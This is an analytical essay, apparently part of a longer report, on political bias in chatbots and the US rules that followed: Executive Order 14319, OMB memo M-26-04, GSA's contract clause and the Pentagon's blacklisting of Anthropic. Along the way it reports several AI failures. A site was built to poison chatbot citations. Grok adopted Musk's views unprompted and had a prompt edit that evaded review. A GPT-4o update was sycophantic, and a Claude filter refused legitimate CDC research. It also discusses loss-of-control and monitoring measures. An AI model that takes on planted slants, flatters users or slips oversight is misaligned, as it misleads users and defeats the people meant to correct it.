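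Someone may also plant the sources on purpose. Before the American midterms, Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website meant to influence what chatbots told voters. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. A citation doesn't prove that the site changed an answer's slant, but a chatbot that relied on it could acquire a lean intended by someone other than its developer.

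The developers still bear some responsibility. Gemini's results in June show that a company can get balanced answers to these questions, and Hall told the Post he was surprised that the others hadn't caught up. OpenAI has known about the complaints since early 2023. If a lean persists for years after people have pointed it out, and a competitor has shown that it is avoidable, the developer is at least tolerating it, or has chosen a definition of bias that barely captures it. Tolerating a lean is a choice, though a much weaker one than deliberately programming it, as Marc Andreessen alleged Google did.

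An exception to a model's usual political lean suggests developer intervention more strongly than the lean itself does. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public stance. The Decoder thought this pointed to deliberate intervention, at least on certain topics. That may well be right, since Musk has strong feelings on the subject and Grok leaned left on so much else. But in 2025 Grok 4 had already looked up Musk's opinions and adopted them without being asked, so even an answer that matches his views exactly might not be one that xAI chose.

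## The US order against "woke AI" and the contract rules that followed

Until the summer of 2025, people argued mostly on social media about whether a developer had meant its chatbot to lean politically. The question gained some legal weight on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into language models that the government buys. Its leading example of a faulty model is a set of pictures that can only be Gemini's.

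### Whom the order binds

The order directly binds only the heads of federal agencies. They may buy only large language models built in accordance with two "unbiased AI principles", and they must write those principles into their contracts, which is how the rules reach companies. A vendor that breaks such a contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Trump did not apply the rules to the rest of the market, on the ground that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order gives nobody a right to sue.

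The *truth-seeking* principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This second principle includes the ban on intentional encoding.

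The order is less rigid than its title suggests. Trump instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, to account for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. OMB also had to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, test results or similar documents. A vendor could apparently meet that requirement with a model that has a declared slant, though it would still have trouble with the requirement to be neutral.

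### Google's mistake in the order's words

The order gives three examples of what it calls DEI in AI. One model changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third example, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no company, but Gizmodo's *Can ‘MechaHitler’ Pass Trump’s Anti-Woke AI Test?* took all three to be references to Gemini. If so, the order's examples of a seemingly industry-wide problem all come from one product.

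According to the order, the model changed the race of historical figures "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy." Google's Prabhakar Raghavan said the company's tuning for variety had failed to account for requests where variety was plainly wrong. Both accounts have Google deliberately making pictures more diverse. But the order's wording implies that Google saw a conflict between diversity and accuracy and chose diversity, while in Raghavan's account it overlooked the conflict.

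Mike Solana's anonymous sources said the team had received warnings before the launch, which gives the order's version some support. But ignoring a warning is different from training a model to disregard history, and nobody has published a guideline for Gemini to do so. "Trained" may also be imprecise, since the most likely mechanism was the rewriting of users' requests.

Image-generation failures inspired the order, and its first two examples are about pictures, but its mandatory rules apply only to models that produce "natural-language responses". OMB later told agencies to follow its guidance for image generators "where practicable".

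### What "intentionally" leaves out

Under an exception to the ban, developers may build in a partisan or ideological judgment if the user's prompt calls for it or the user can easily see it. The order does not define "developers" or "intentionally", and both words are hard to apply to the failures of 2024 and 2025.

Suppose an agency chose to apply the principles to images and had to assess an overcorrection like Gemini's. Google intended a request for a chef to produce people of several ethnicities, but it probably did not intend a Black German soldier of 1943. If the relevant judgment is the general one about chefs, Google encoded it intentionally, and the exception for accessible judgments would not help because users couldn't see how their prompts were rewritten. If the judgment has to be the one visible in the offending picture, nobody made it. The truth-seeking principle is much easier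 to apply because it doesn't require intent, and the picture is historically inaccurate whatever anyone meant by it.

The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 is a difficult case because somebody almost certainly meant to encode a political judgment, but xAI disowned it. The ban would apply only if an employee who evades review still counts as the developer. Companies often have to answer for what their employees do at work, so an agency might well reject xAI's excuse. Even then, xAI would probably have kept a contract, because it reversed the change within a day and the order gives vendors time to fix a violation.

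A lean that arises from training data seems to fall outside the ban, since nobody encoded it on purpose. The broader demand that a model be neutral might still cover it, but Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that there is "no neutral default". Models absorb assumptions about roles and norms from the text they learn from, and later training and system prompts select among those assumptions. The paper is about social identity rather than political parties, but its argument also applies to the order. A developer who wants to remove a leftward lean has to decide where the middle lies on the death penalty, for example, and then train the model toward it. That developer is intentionally encoding what is arguably a political judgment, while one who never checks for a lean is not.

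The wording could discourage companies from testing their models for political lean. A company that measures a lean and releases the model anyway would find it harder to claim that the lean was unintended.

### What vendors have to disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memo M-26-04 from OMB's director, turned the order into instructions for agencies. It is dated December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency buys, for any use. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the guidance there too. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, which must give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB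 extends it.

Every vendor of a language model has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a channel for complaints about biased answers

Large developers publish most of this already.

An agency that wants more assurance may also request the system prompt, particularly its guidance for questions on which reliable information conflicts or is open to interpretation. It may ask what the filters block, how the vendor tests for political bias, what the results were, and what a reseller has added to someone else's model. Vought left these requests to the agency's judgment because a chatbot for the public needs closer examination than a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

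This is sensible, but it makes the documents most relevant to Gemini and Grok optional. A usage policy and a summary of test scores probably would not have revealed Google's rewriting of requests or the paragraph someone added to Grok's prompt. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before they exercise an option to extend them.

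Vought also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor "refuses to take corrective action". Termination under this rule depends more on whether the vendor fixes the slant than on whether it was intended, so a company that slants its model on purpose can keep the contract by removing the slant when someone notices. It is less clear what happens to a company that tries to remove an accidental slant and can't. Failing is not the same as refusing, but the order itself allows termination for any violation that remains after the time allowed for fixing it.

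Rules of this kind can be justified without the order's examples. An official who has a chatbot summarize ten thousand public comments on a proposed regulation cannot easily tell whether the summary favors one side. Trump's order describes an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas, and most people would probably accept that if they could agree on which models do so. The government is also spending its own money, and buyers routinely specify what they want. Disclosure helps even a buyer with no interest in politics. In February 2025, users were able to access Grok's prompt, which is how they found the line shielding Musk and Trump from criticism.

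### From "unbiased" to "reasonable efforts"

The principles became much harder to defend once officials tried to write them into a contract. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It copied both principles but omitted the exception for judgments that users had prompted or could readily see. That exception had been one of the order's main concessions to developers.

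GSA published a second draft in June and asked for comments again. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two drafts for the law firm Jenner & Block and found that only the rules on bias had become stricter. The June draft also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA would now have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

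GSA issued the clause around the start of October, according to Will's (2026) FedScoop article, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause as issued |
|---|---|---|---|
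| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the unbiased AI principles | Ensure the principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty |
| Ideology | No favoring dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", no intentional partisan judgments | No favoring "ideological dogma", DEI not named | No ban on embedding partisan judgments |
| Government tests | At any time, by undisclosed methods | The same, but GSA must reveal the methods if it penalizes a vendor for bias | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
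| Vendor's costs if terminated for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | The same, up to a limit set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

Between the drafts and the final clause, companies and civil liberties groups both told GSA, in effect, that nobody knew what the principles required. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are not clear enough for engineers to turn into reliable technical measures. It also saw a contradiction between the requirement to detect and reduce bias and the neutrality principle, which seemed to forbid vendors to filter a model's output, one way of reducing bias. And companies could hardly design a product to pass tests whose contents the government did not disclose.

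Many contractors also sell access to other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, wrote that its members generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic" system does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that three Republican senators had raised a related concern in June about contractors' liability for their AI suppliers. These companies had an obvious interest in lighter duties, but measurements of chatbots' politics suggest they were right that their control over their products is limited.

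CDT, EFF, the Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), four groups that work on civil liberties and democracy, argued in April that the March draft contradicted itself by requiring neutrality while naming a viewpoint the government disliked. The order's definition of DEI supports their argument. It includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a model that explained either term to a student might be judged noncompliant, depending on the evaluator. The groups also objected to a provision that barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, which they feared would force vendors to remove safeguards. The provision appeared during the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and GSA dropped it in June.

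By August the groups were mainly concerned about the government's discretion. EPIC (2026), which joined CDT, EFF and the advocacy group Upturn in a second letter, warned that undefined requirements, judged by the government's own benchmarks, would let an administration pressure developers to suit its politics. This pressure could work even if no vendor lost a contract. A company that suspects officials will hold a frank answer about racial discrimination against it may soften the answer in advance, perhaps for all its customers.

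The critics got most of what they wanted. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) asked for her reaction. She thought the changes showed that the requirement was unworkable both technically and contractually. The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to them on request. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor dealt with the problem.

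Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she wanted the government to evaluate models for bias. But the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" alarmed her because it could become code for whatever officials had decided was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT considered the final version far less open to political abuse, but thought it left an official "a little bit of room" to coerce a vendor. Both concerns seem fair, because GSA could soften its own clause but not repeal the order, and the official who decides what to test for works for the president who signed it.

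### The Pentagon and Grok

The Pentagon kept the language that GSA had mostly abandoned. In a memo of October 20, 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded military buyers that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia attached a form for choosing which disclosures to demand, along with wording for vendor requests and contracts. Buyers may adapt all of it to the risks of a particular purchase. A company selling the same model to two agencies could therefore promise one reasonable efforts toward accuracy and the other full compliance with both principles.

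The Pentagon is also Grok's most prominent federal customer. In July 2025 it made awards to xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, July 15, 2025). Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" that same month, and Trump signed his order about a week after the awards. Gizmodo found the combination absurd and complained that the order ignored well-documented biases against people of color, such as models attributing negative qualities to users who write in African American Vernacular English.

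The omission of Grok is hard to defend by the order's own standards. In July, xAI officially and deliberately told Grok that it need not fear offending "politically correct" people, and users couldn't readily see this instruction because xAI had left it out of the prompts it published. The instruction is a better example of intentional encoding than anything known about Gemini's pictures. Grok's replies about South Africa in May were also at least as inaccurate as Gemini's picture of an Asian Founding Father.

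The purchases are weaker evidence of favoritism. The awards came before the order and months before OMB's memo, so the new terms did not yet exist. Google also received an award, although the order's examples came from its chatbot. Neither company's failures kept it out of the Pentagon's program in 2025, which suggests indifference to those failures more than partisanship.

The rules were in place by September 2026. The Pentagon then added Grok for Government and a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reported that both were accredited for controlled unclassified information, which is a matter of data security rather than neutrality. In Convovo's October test, Grok chose mostly Republicans and GPT mostly Democrats when forced to name a candidate. The models on GenAI.mil may behave differently,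 but a strict neutrality rule would presumably have given the Pentagon reason to question both. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because neither the order nor OMB's memo requires agencies to publish their assessments.

### Provisions that would also catch a failure of control

The ban on intentional encoding is of little use for detecting a failure of control because it concerns what developers intended. Several of the more routine provisions would help whatever the cause of the failure, and so would the phrase that worried McSherry, "unsolicited ideological content." Grok's remarks about farm murders in answers about baseball clearly fit that description. To test for such content, an agency could ask a model a thousand questions about sports, recipes and spreadsheets and count the answers that bring up politics. The same test could have found the goblins in OpenAI's models by counting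 mentions of goblins instead. The agency would not have to decide where the political center is.

Documents that a vendor supplies with its bid describe the model on that day, but the model can change later, as Grok did when somebody altered it at 3:15 one morning. GSA's right to run automated tests covers models already in use, so the tests could catch such a change. Vendors resent the secrecy of the tests. It prevents developers from training a model to pass the specific questions, but it also makes an unfair test hard to challenge. The June draft required GSA to reveal its methods if it penalized a vendor for bias, which seems better than either full secrecy or full disclosure.

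Under the clause as issued, vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful, according to Will. This works only if the company recognizes the change as harmful. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update looked good, so it would have had nothing to report until users complained. The GSA's March draft had a better remedy for that kind of mistake. Vendors would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a new major version before withdrawing the old one, so an agency could have put the same questions to both.

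A separate rule in the drafts, on security incidents, may be more useful for unauthorized changes. It required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours. The federal definition of an incident includes threats to the integrity of an information system, so an employee's secret edit to a prompt could well qualify. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a similar 72-hour deadline in the issued version for any material violation of the clause.

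The March draft required a system to summarize the steps between a user's request and its answer, which would have made it difficult to keep rewriting requests secretly. The Business Software Alliance opposed such records in July, arguing that they could expose trade secrets and might require logging that vendors don't have. A summary as short as "added ethnicities to the request" would reveal very little. From it, users in February 2024 would have learned most of what they were trying to work out from the words on a medieval king's sign.

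Nearly all of these measures detect a failure after it has reached government employees. An agency then has the right to suspend the model, whether or not the developer has found the cause. The order, OMB's memo and GSA's March draft do not require vendors to have a second person approve changes to a system prompt, which is roughly the safeguard that someone at xAI got around.

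## How the word "woke" spread from chatbot answers to safety measures

The federal contract rules deal with a model's opinions. By the time they took effect, prominent Republicans were also using the word "woke" against measures meant to prevent much larger harm. Zvi Mowshowitz had feared this during the uproar over Gemini in February 2024. He predicted that if people associated restrictions on AI with Gemini's pictures, and especially if critics called the restrictions "woke", they would oppose all restrictions for that reason. These would include rules on deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) and eventually measures to keep AI from killing everyone. At the time, he had seen someone make this mistake only once.

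He was right that people would call measures against catastrophe "woke". It is much less clear that Gemini's pictures led them to do so, or that the label did much to defeat such measures.

### Four meanings of "safety"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "safety", which AI developers use for several different aims.

| Aim | What could go wrong | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive content | A chatbot writes a racist joke. | The chatbot refuses such requests. |
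| Fairness | An image model draws nearly every doctor as a white man. | The developer adds variety to requests. |
| Preventing misuse | Someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon. | Filters block dangerous answers, and terms of use forbid certain work. |
| Keeping control | A capable system acts against its operators' wishes, and they cannot stop it. | The developer tests the system before release and keeps it away from some tasks. |

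Gemini's pictures came from a fairness measure, and its refusals probably came from too much caution about offensive content. Neither failure is a reason to drop a filter against biological weapons. But developers pursue all four aims with much the same tools, mainly fine-tuning, filters and written instructions. Users often can't tell which aim led to a refusal.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Presumably a filter against biological misuse had wrongly flagged legitimate disease research. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The government's lawyers still brought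 up the incident repeatedly when they later had to justify blacklisting the company.

AI researchers had also been arguing about which of these aims mattered. People who study discrimination have often accused those who fear extinction of distracting the public from harm that is already happening. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction, complained in his forecast that the "ethicists" could harm everyone else's efforts along with their own.

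### Andreessen's equation

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release and more than a year before the uproar over Gemini, Marc Andreessen posted on Twitter that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were all the same thing.

Andreessen was more careful in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which distinguished the fear that AI will kill everyone from the fear that it will spread hate speech and misinformation. He noted that people who feared extinction were frustrated to see others take over their movement and its vocabulary. But he rejected both fears. He thought the belief in extinction resembled a cult, and he compared efforts to align AI with human values to social media moderation, which he believed had grown from banning a few terrible things into policing ordinary opinions.

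The comparison with social media is reasonable for offensive content, since that dispute is about what people may say. It works badly for keeping AI systems under control, because a system that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage whatever political slant its answers have.

Andreessen already held this position before Gemini's pictures appeared, so they can't have caused it. But he used them as a vivid example, and was still doing so in December 2024, when he said that Google had produced a Black George Washington on purpose.

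### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance used the same example on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He later said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance listed excessive regulation and ideological bias separately among his four points, but he brought them together halfway through the speech. He warned of "massive players" who wanted to use AI to censor users or control their thoughts, and then asked who was demanding the most aggressive regulation. He answered that it was very often the companies that already dominated the market. When one of them asked for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He then moved immediately to "ahistorical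 social agendas" in AI, and to image generators that showed George Washington as Black and America's First World War soldiers as women.

Vance's suspicion of large companies is an ordinary economic argument whose merits don't depend on the pictures Gemini drew. He also didn't claim that safety rules lead to such pictures. He concluded from them that American AI should be free of ideological bias and should never restrict free speech. But his listeners could easily conclude that the companies asking for safety rules were the ones rewriting history. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which is full of praise for the speech, combines the two complaints in one phrase, describing the regulation he rejected as "risk-averse, speech-limiting".

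A year after Google withdrew Gemini's pictures, the vice president used them in a speech against AI regulation. The speech is the best evidence that the pictures had the effect Mowshowitz feared.

### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, went further in October 2025. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue *regulatory capture*, which means getting the government to write rules that suit a company, such as rules that burden smaller competitors. Within days he added that Anthropic's real agenda was to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI regulation through Democratic states such as California.

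Anthropic had just supported a California law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law doesn't require anyone to add diversity to a model. Sacks may have been thinking of Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which he also criticized because he expected it to push developers to build DEI into their models. That worry is sensible for a fairness rule, because a company that may be liable for unequal outcomes has a reason to correct for them, and Google had shown how badly such a correction can go. The worry doesn't apply to a law on catastrophes, and Sacks made no effort to distinguish the two. His remark fits the forecast better than Vance's speech does.

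### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

Four months later, Trump himself called Anthropic woke in a dispute over limits on weapons and surveillance. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

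In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It kept the limit on weapons because, it said, Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic was applying the control frame to its own product.

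The limit on surveillance depended more on values. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Critics who thought the company was acting on its values were partly right, though opposition to mass surveillance is not limited to one party.

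Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If they said this, a commander had good reason to object. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made this case without calling anyone woke. He argued that a company may refuse the government's business but cannot expect to be part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

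### Who said "woke"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already used the word more broadly in January. The Associated Press reported that he wanted military AI to operate without ideological constraints that limit lawful military uses, and then added, "AI will not be woke." In his strategy memo of January 9, he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, a requirement that closely resembles Trump's 2025 order. In the next sentence, he asked for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications, which concerns what the military may do with a model rather than what the model says.

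On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

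Hegseth followed about an hour later with the supply chain designation. Without using the word "woke", his post referred to corporate "virtue-signaling", the "ideological whims of Big Tech" and the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI causing human extinction.

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services soon did the same, though presumably neither had autonomous weapons.

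Claude's opinions had almost nothing to do with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but the court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could reach or alter a model once the military had it. In The Washington Post's June test, Claude leaned left about as often as Grok and much less often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the Pentagon later added both Grok and ChatGPT to its own AI platform.

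### The case in two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It won the California case on August 27, 2026. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She cited Trump's "WOKE COMPANY" post and Hegseth's remarks about virtue-signaling as evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public stance rather than protecting themselves from sabotage.

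Lin found their conduct hard to explain any other way. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new, more capable model. Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

An appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, voting two to one to uphold the designation Hegseth had made under the second law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the ruling on September 25. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's responsibility.

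At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had been worried about control of the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box." Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only Anthropic, because the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That leaves the government's distrust of the company as the explanation.

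On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California and Washington decisions can both stand for now because they concern different laws.

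The dispute did not divide people neatly by party. The libertarian Cato Institute and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both joined briefs for Anthropic in the Washington case. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) argued that the blacklisting violated free speech and threatened the free market. AFPI says it filed the only brief from an outside group on the government's side. But Anthropic's supporters were defending a company's right to refuse, which they could do whether or not they thought its safety limits were wise.

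### People who said "woke" and wanted safety rules

Elon Musk fits the forecast least well. He probably did more than anyone to spread the phrase "woke AI", but he also used Gemini to warn about human extinction. In 2024 he wrote on X that an AI programmed to push for diversity at all costs, as he said Gemini had been, might kill people to achieve it. In interviews that year he brought up Gemini's answer that misgendering someone would be worse than nuclear war. He reasoned that a powerful AI with that priority might decide to eliminate all humans so that nobody could be misgendered.

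This is a version of a familiar argument about loss of control, in which a capable system with a badly chosen goal, whether diversity or making paperclips, pursues it by means its makers would never have accepted. It describes Gemini poorly, because the pictures most likely came from prompt rewriting, and no one has shown that the model was pursuing diversity as a goal. But Musk's complaint about bias made him more worried about catastrophe. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. In September 2026, according to Axios, he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

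Some Republican officials have also supported rules for the most capable models. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. In the summer of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described it as a national version of the approach in California's SB 53 and a similar New York law, with published safety plans, incident reports and a definition of catastrophic risk. Sacks had attacked Anthropic for supporting similar rules in California.

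The Trump administration sometimes distinguished between the meanings of "safety". On the day Trump signed the order against "woke AI", the White House also published an AI Action Plan. The plan recommended removing references to DEI and misinformation from the government's guide to managing AI risks, but it also called for research into understanding and controlling AI models, and for government evaluation of the national security risks of the most capable ones. Mowshowitz had given deepfakes as the example of something the backlash might leave unrestricted, but two months before the order Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2.

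Opponents of safety rules also had arguments unrelated to bias. In November 2026, when Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks had made the same charge a year earlier, before he mentioned "Woke AI". Anyone who believes this charge would presumably oppose Amodei's plan even if every chatbot were neutral.

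### How far the forecast came true

Mowshowitz was right about the direction in which the use of "woke" was moving. In 2024 the word mostly described chatbots' pictures and answers. By early 2026 the president was calling a company "woke" because it wouldn't let its model be used to kill without a human decision, and one of his advisers had used the word to criticize regulation that included a law on catastrophes.

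He was wrong about "all restrictions". Politicians who disliked "woke AI" still voted for rules on deepfakes and proposed tests for loss of control. Sacks and Trump also applied "woke" to Anthropic more than to any particular measure. Party cues usually work this way, since people who distrust a company can form an opinion of its safety plan without reading it. This may hurt Anthropic more than the safety measures it supports, because Obernolte could propose much the same rules without the company's reputation.

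Gemini's pictures are only slightly to blame for the spread of "woke" from chatbot answers to safety measures. Andreessen had made the connection before the pictures existed, and Trump and Hegseth didn't mention them when they announced the blacklisting. Only Vance, in his speech, connected the pictures directly with an argument against regulation, and even he used them to support a point about bias.

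It is also hard to find a rule meant to prevent AI catastrophes that failed mainly because someone called it woke. SB 1047, the most prominent AI catastrophe bill to fail in 2024, had Musk's support. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed it that September, and his main objection was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

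## Did the argument about bias draw attention away from control?

Calling safety measures "woke" seems to have defeated very few of them. But the argument about bias may have done harm that is harder to see, because people who spent the weeks after each failure arguing about a company's politics may have missed what the failure showed about the company's control over its own product.

### The two episodes side by side

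| | Gemini, February 2024 | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer wanted | Pictures that show a range of people | No such change, according to xAI. Whoever made it apparently wanted Grok to treat "white genocide" as real. |
| What happened | Racially diverse soldiers of Nazi Germany, and refusals to draw white people | Remarks about farm murders in answers about baseball and puppies, mostly without endorsing the claim |
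| Control that failed | Control of output | Control of changes, and probably control of output |
| How soon it stopped | About two days after the first viral posts | Within a day of the change |
| What the developer disclosed | Two tuning errors, in general terms | The time and nature of the change, and later Grok's system prompts, but not the instruction itself |
| Whom critics blamed | Google's staff, its culture and its chief executive | Musk |

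In both failures, an instruction applied to far more requests than it suited. Google's was probably a rule for rewriting requests, which worked for pictures of chefs and dog walkers but had no exception for history. Grok's, if the text that Tufekci obtained is accurate, was a paragraph about South Africa that explicitly covered unrelated questions. An engineer who knew nothing about either company's politics would probably advise both to specify when the instruction applies and to test it on a few hundred ordinary requests before release.

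Both developers could also stop the misbehavior, because they ran the models themselves and could switch off a feature or restore an old prompt. But somebody had to notice the problem first, and users did, within hours in Grok's case. Raghavan acknowledged that he couldn't promise Gemini would never again produce offensive results. He promised only that Google would "continue to take action whenever we identify an issue," which doesn't help with failures that nobody notices.

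### What would count as diversion

The argument about bias clearly got a large share of the attention in both episodes, but it diverted attention from control only if control would otherwise have received more. Suppose a chatbot failure with no political content leads to 100 articles, 50 of which discuss how the company lost control, while a political failure leads to 10,000 articles, 200 of which discuss it. The share falls from 50 percent to 2 percent, but four times as many articles discuss control. In this example, politics would have diverted attention only if that number had fallen below 50.

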